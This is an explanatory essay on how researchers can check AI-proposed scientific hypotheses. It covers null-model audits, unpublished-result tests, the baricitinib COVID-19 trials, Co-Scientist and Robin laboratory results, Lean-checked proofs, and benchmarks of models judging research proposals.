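Agreement with experts, the measure that made Watson look better than it was, is least useful for judging the most original ideas. If a program proposed that a common heartburn pill slows Parkinson's disease, neurologists could say whether the idea sounded plausible, but they would never have seen anyone try it, and if they all believed it already, the program would not have discovered anything.

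The argument is partly right, but each of its steps claims too much.

### Checking without an answer key

People check weather forecasts without having a better forecaster. They write the forecast down and look out of the window the next day.

A laboratory can do the same with a program. Suppose the program names 10 compounds from a collection of 200 as likely to protect nerve cells in a dish. The researchers must record this list before testing anything, because anyone could pick compounds that work after seeing the results. They then test all 200 and find that 20 work. Ten compounds picked at random would include one working compound on average. If the program's list includes six, luck is a poor explanation, since a random list would do that well only about once in 13,000 tries.

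Researchers can also try to refute a claim with a quick test. *When AI Does Science* (2025) audits KOSMOS, an AI system that proposes scientific discoveries, on problems in radiation biology. The audit treats each output as an untested hypothesis and compares it with a **null model**, a simple alternative that contains no real insight. In an invented example, a system claims that the activity of five particular genes predicts how strongly cells react to radiation, with a correlation of 0.5. A researcher draws 1,000 random sets of five genes from the same data. If 300 of those sets correlate at least as strongly, the correlation no longer supports the claim, and the researcher can find this out without knowing which genes really matter. KOSMOS had mixed results in the audit. A claim can pass this kind of test and still be wrong, so the method is better at ruling out false claims than at confirming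 true ones.

A second laboratory that repeats an experiment can catch mistakes that only the first one made, such as using a contaminated sample, but not mistakes that both make.

Splitting a claim into parts, such as the target, molecule and benefit claims behind a new drug, often helps too. Researchers could find out within weeks, from samples of spinal fluid, whether the heartburn pill gets near the brain. If it doesn't, the drug probably won't work, and they can learn that without waiting years to see whether patients decline more slowly.

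Another option is to test the source instead of the claim, using questions whose answers somebody knows but hasn't published. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test of Co-Scientist, a system Google built on its Gemini models to propose research hypotheses. A group of biologists had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. Before publishing, they asked Co-Scientist the same question. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into more kinds of bacteria.

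Physicists have done this on a larger scale, giving AI agents 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a world expert up to about a day. According to *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 98% correctly for less than $3 per problem.

A record like that is a good reason to trust the agent's answer to the next problem of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to trust a proposal about Parkinson's disease, which is hard because nobody has collected the necessary facts about the body. The single match on bacteria also doesn't show how often Co-Scientist is right.

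Every one of these checks relies on something more trustworthy than the machine, such as a laboratory test or an unpublished result. That source only has to be more trustworthy on one narrow point. It can also be an observation that someone makes later, without knowing in advance what they will see.

### Baricitinib

The best-known example of such a later observation involves baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis pill. BenevolentAI, the London company whose eczema drug later failed, proposed baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19 in February 2020, when nobody knew which treatments would work.

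The company keeps a **knowledge graph**, a database of drugs, proteins, diseases and biological processes, with links that record how they are related. Software that reads scientific papers supplied nearly 20% of the links. The graph held little about the new virus, so in early 2020 the software added about 40,000 links from recent coronavirus papers, according to *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021), whose authors all worked for the company.

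The company's scientists did much of the rest. They searched the graph for the human proteins most closely associated with the infection and got 556. They arranged these into a network and reworked it three times, looking for an approved drug that would calm the immune system's overreaction and also make it harder for the virus to enter cells. The search left three candidates, baricitinib, fedratinib and ruxolitinib, according to *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*. Baricitinib looked best because patients could take it once a day and its side effects were acceptable.

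*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a review from September 2026, credits the AI with helping researchers reach the hypothesis sooner by linking known pharmacology to the disease. Laboratory experiments then confirmed that baricitinib acts on the proteins that were thought to help the virus enter cells. Researchers could check this part of the claim without treating anyone.

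Randomized trials tested whether baricitinib helped patients. In ACTT-2, 1,033 hospital patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir plus either baricitinib or a placebo. The median time to recovery was 7 days with baricitinib and 8 days with the placebo, according to *Antirheumatic Drugs against COVID-19 from the Perspective of Rheumatologists*. Patients already on high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask gained more, recovering in 10 days instead of 18. Within 28 days, 5.1% of the baricitinib group and 7.2% of the placebo group had died, according to *Cancer and COVID-19*. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six.

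Larger trials gave a clearer answer on deaths. COV-BARRIER found lower mortality with baricitinib among 1,525 patients, and the FDA approved the drug for hospital patients with COVID-19 in May 2022, according to *A Comprehensive Review on the Efficacy of Several Pharmacologic Agents*. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2022) reported the largest trial, which was British, in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*. It covered 8,156 patients, and baricitinib cut deaths within 28 days by 13%, according to *Antivirals in COVID-19*.

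Estimates of baricitinib's benefit varied widely. In an offshoot of COV-BARRIER with only 101 critically ill patients, 39% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 58% of the others, a reduction of a third. *Baricitinib for the Management of SARS-CoV-2-Infected Patients* (Manoharan and Lee, 2022) pooled four randomized trials and found 26% fewer deaths, with a range of 6% to 42% and marked differences between the trials. RECOVERY's estimate of 13% fewer deaths is the most precise single figure. Small trials can exaggerate a benefit by chance, but the trials also differed in their patients and in the other treatments given.

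Steroids may explain some of that variation. Among 223 patients in ACTT-2 who were also taking steroids, baricitinib made no difference to recovery time, according to *SARS-CoV-2 and Coronavirus Disease Mitigation*. Another trial compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone and found no significant difference in how many patients survived without a ventilator. Both drugs calm the immune system, so their effects may overlap.

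Doctors already knew that baricitinib reduces inflammation, so the more original part of the proposal was that the drug would also keep the virus out of cells. Trials found that baricitinib works in COVID-19, but they measured recovery and death, so they couldn't show which of the two effects helped patients. The more original idea could still be wrong, which affects how much credit the AI deserves.

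The trials supplied the trustworthy answer that was missing in February 2020, but it came late and, as with any randomized trial, only as an average across patients. RECOVERY's results took more than two years, even with an approved drug, the urgency of a pandemic and plenty of patients.

The most famous success of this way of finding drugs, baricitinib, is also a poor basis for judging it. Smith and colleagues mention another team whose knowledge graph picked out 41 approved drugs for COVID-19. By 2021, steroids had helped patients, hydroxychloroquine generally hadn't, and as far as Smith and colleagues knew, nobody had tested the others in a randomized trial. The untested drugs could include another effective treatment or many that don't work.

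### What a positive cell test is worth

Laboratory tests can give some evidence about a drug idea before any trial. Suppose that 5 of every 100 drug ideas from a program would help patients, and that a test on cells comes out positive for 80% of the good ideas and 30% of the useless ones. Of 100 ideas, about 4 good ones and 28 or 29 useless ones would pass, so an idea that passes has about a 12% chance of working, up from 5%. That could justify a more expensive test, but it's far too low to justify treating people outside a trial.

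The calculation needs the 80% and the 30%. As with the predictive validity of any laboratory measure, researchers can learn these figures only by following earlier ideas all the way to patients. Without that work, nobody can tell whether a positive cell test has raised the odds a lot or not at all.

Nobody can validate a treatment on the day a machine proposes it. Validation takes time and money, and some rare diseases will never have enough patients for a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit. A program can also propose treatments much faster than hospitals can test them, so most will stay unvalidated, and somebody has to choose which ones to test.

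### The hypotheses of 2025 and 2026

Co-Scientist shows how many candidates have to be narrowed down before testing. Its software agents propose hypotheses, criticize them and debate them in pairs, and the winning hypotheses gain points, as in chess ratings. For one project, Gottweis and colleagues gave it about 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or about 78,000 possible pairings. Oncologists received its 30 top-ranked ideas for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and picked five drugs for testing.

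Google first presented Co-Scientist in February 2025. FutureHouse, an American research organization, introduced a rival system, Robin, later that year, and Nature published papers on both in May 2026. Robin, which used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. According to Nature Asia (2026), it suggested a process in retinal cells to target and drugs that nobody had proposed for the disease.

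| System | What it proposed | Who chose what to test | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Approved drugs for leukemia | Oncologists, from its top 30 | Cancer cell lines | 3 of 5 inhibited the cells |
| Co-Scientist | Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in leukemia | Experts, who picked three | Cancer cell lines | 1 of 3 did |
| Co-Scientist | Targets for liver scarring | Experts, who picked three | Miniature livers grown from human cells | Drugs against 2 of 3 reduced scarring |
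| Robin | Drugs for dry macular degeneration | Researchers working with the system | Cells | Candidates for further testing |

Google's collaborators and FutureHouse's own researchers did this work, and none of it involved patients. Both teams say their candidates need further laboratory testing and clinical trials.

Three successes out of five are hard to interpret because many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish and the study had no comparison group. Gottweis and colleagues could have tested five drugs that the oncologists chose without the software, or five drawn at random from the list, just as the KOSMOS audit used random genes. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the success is due to Co-Scientist, how much to the oncologists and how much to an easy test.

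Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was the strongest of the three. It inhibited several leukemia cell lines at very low concentrations. But it had already done little on its own in a Phase 2 study of leukemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which might work. In a later analysis, though, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had a lot of treatment, a group similar to the one in the Phase 2 study.

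KIRA6, the one success among the drugs without earlier evidence, has a similar problem. It inhibited one leukemia cell line at 10 nanomolar and cells without leukemia at 180, so there could be a dose that harms the cancer and spares healthy tissue. But it inhibited two other leukemia lines only at 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so in a patient whose cancer resembled those, the drug would damage healthy cells first.

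Google has since connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026) describes how Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, in a partly automated reactor. The reactor produced a layered material with "key structural similarities" to the intended one. A quick physical result like this is better evidence than a debate between agents, though a material with a similar structure may not behave the same way.

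Someone also has to interpret the laboratory results. Robin included an agent that analyzed data from its own experiments, and human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same raw data. Tests built from the tidy images in published papers can leave out failed experiments and conflicting observations, so in November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks to test whether agents can interpret messier results reliably.

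### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where people can validate a claim without already knowing the answer. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if they couldn't have found those factors themselves. Likewise, checking each step of a proof is usually much easier than finding the steps.

In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author has to spell out every step, and a small program checks each one against fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether the author is a brilliant mathematician, a student or a machine that often makes mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, that came out of work with Anthropic's Claude. No one had known whether the hypothesis was true, but the program didn't need the answer to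 check the proof.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent a year working, with help from AI, on a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They released Lean-verified proofs for related problems, according to *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024. Lean's guarantee covers only those results, not the original problem.

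Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because whether a drug helps patients doesn't follow from a list of agreed rules. A program could check that an argument about baricitinib contained no logical error, but the argument would still depend on facts that can only be measured, such as how much of the drug reaches the lungs and how the immune system then responds. This is why AI can make rapid, verifiable progress in mathematics while its drug candidates take years to test.

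### Models as judges of research

People who can't test every idea might ask a model which ones are worth testing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined how well models do this for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them. Models then had to say which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers had preferred.

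The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have matched it 77% of the time.

Even the 60% score may be due in large part to luck. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed, the best would have scored about 60% on average. One reason to think Fable 5 did slightly better than guessing is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. General ability didn't guarantee good judgment, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general benchmarks at the time, performed near chance.

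Some of the models' errors look fixable. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about four of the other 18. Changing the order in which a model saw two proposals could also shift its stated confidence by as much as 25 percentage points.

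The researchers' judgments weren't a very firm standard either. At first, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. The benchmark's 77% comes from narrowing these further, to comparisons with a clear gap in scores. Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which talking can clear up. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and only an experiment can settle what a technique will do.

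A LessWrong commenter objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. The objection is fair if *TASTE* is taken as a comparison with careful human judgment, though people often decide what to fund after a quick read.

The bigger limitation is that TASTE, like Watson's concordance, measures agreement. A model with a perfect score would have reproduced the preferences of these ten researchers, but the test doesn't measure whether any of the proposals would have worked.

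Other tests of judgment have much the same limitation. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound machine-learning proposals from unsound ones. Its answer key comes from a conference's records or from experts who read only the proposal. Measured against the experts, Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound ones and accepted 74.4% of the sound ones. Because its verdicts depended so much on the wording of the prompt, its approval alone was very weak evidence that a proposal was sound.

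Co-Scientist also relies on a model as a judge, since its agents score its own hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues say that these scores aren't based on independent ground truth. They also had experts rank the answers of four systems to 11 research questions. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best, was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random rankings.

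*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to measuring an outcome. It compares more than 90,000 proposals, written by models given the scientific literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models could pick up a field's tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the concrete plans that researchers pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which *IdeaTaste* takes as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked.

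That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the ratings. A missed opportunity is an idea that experts underrate, so low expert ratings can't rule one out. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because published papers are mostly ideas that worked. A fairer test would include human proposals that failed.

Testing whether a model can pick good research would require carrying out both proposals it rated highly and proposals it didn't. If 30% of the highly rated projects and 15% of the others succeeded, showing that difference reliably would take about 120 projects of each kind. The human proposals on which Baig and colleagues modeled theirs each call for one or two researchers for four months and up to $60,000 of computing. The computing for 240 such projects could cost up to $14.4 million, a little more than the average Phase 2 drug trial.
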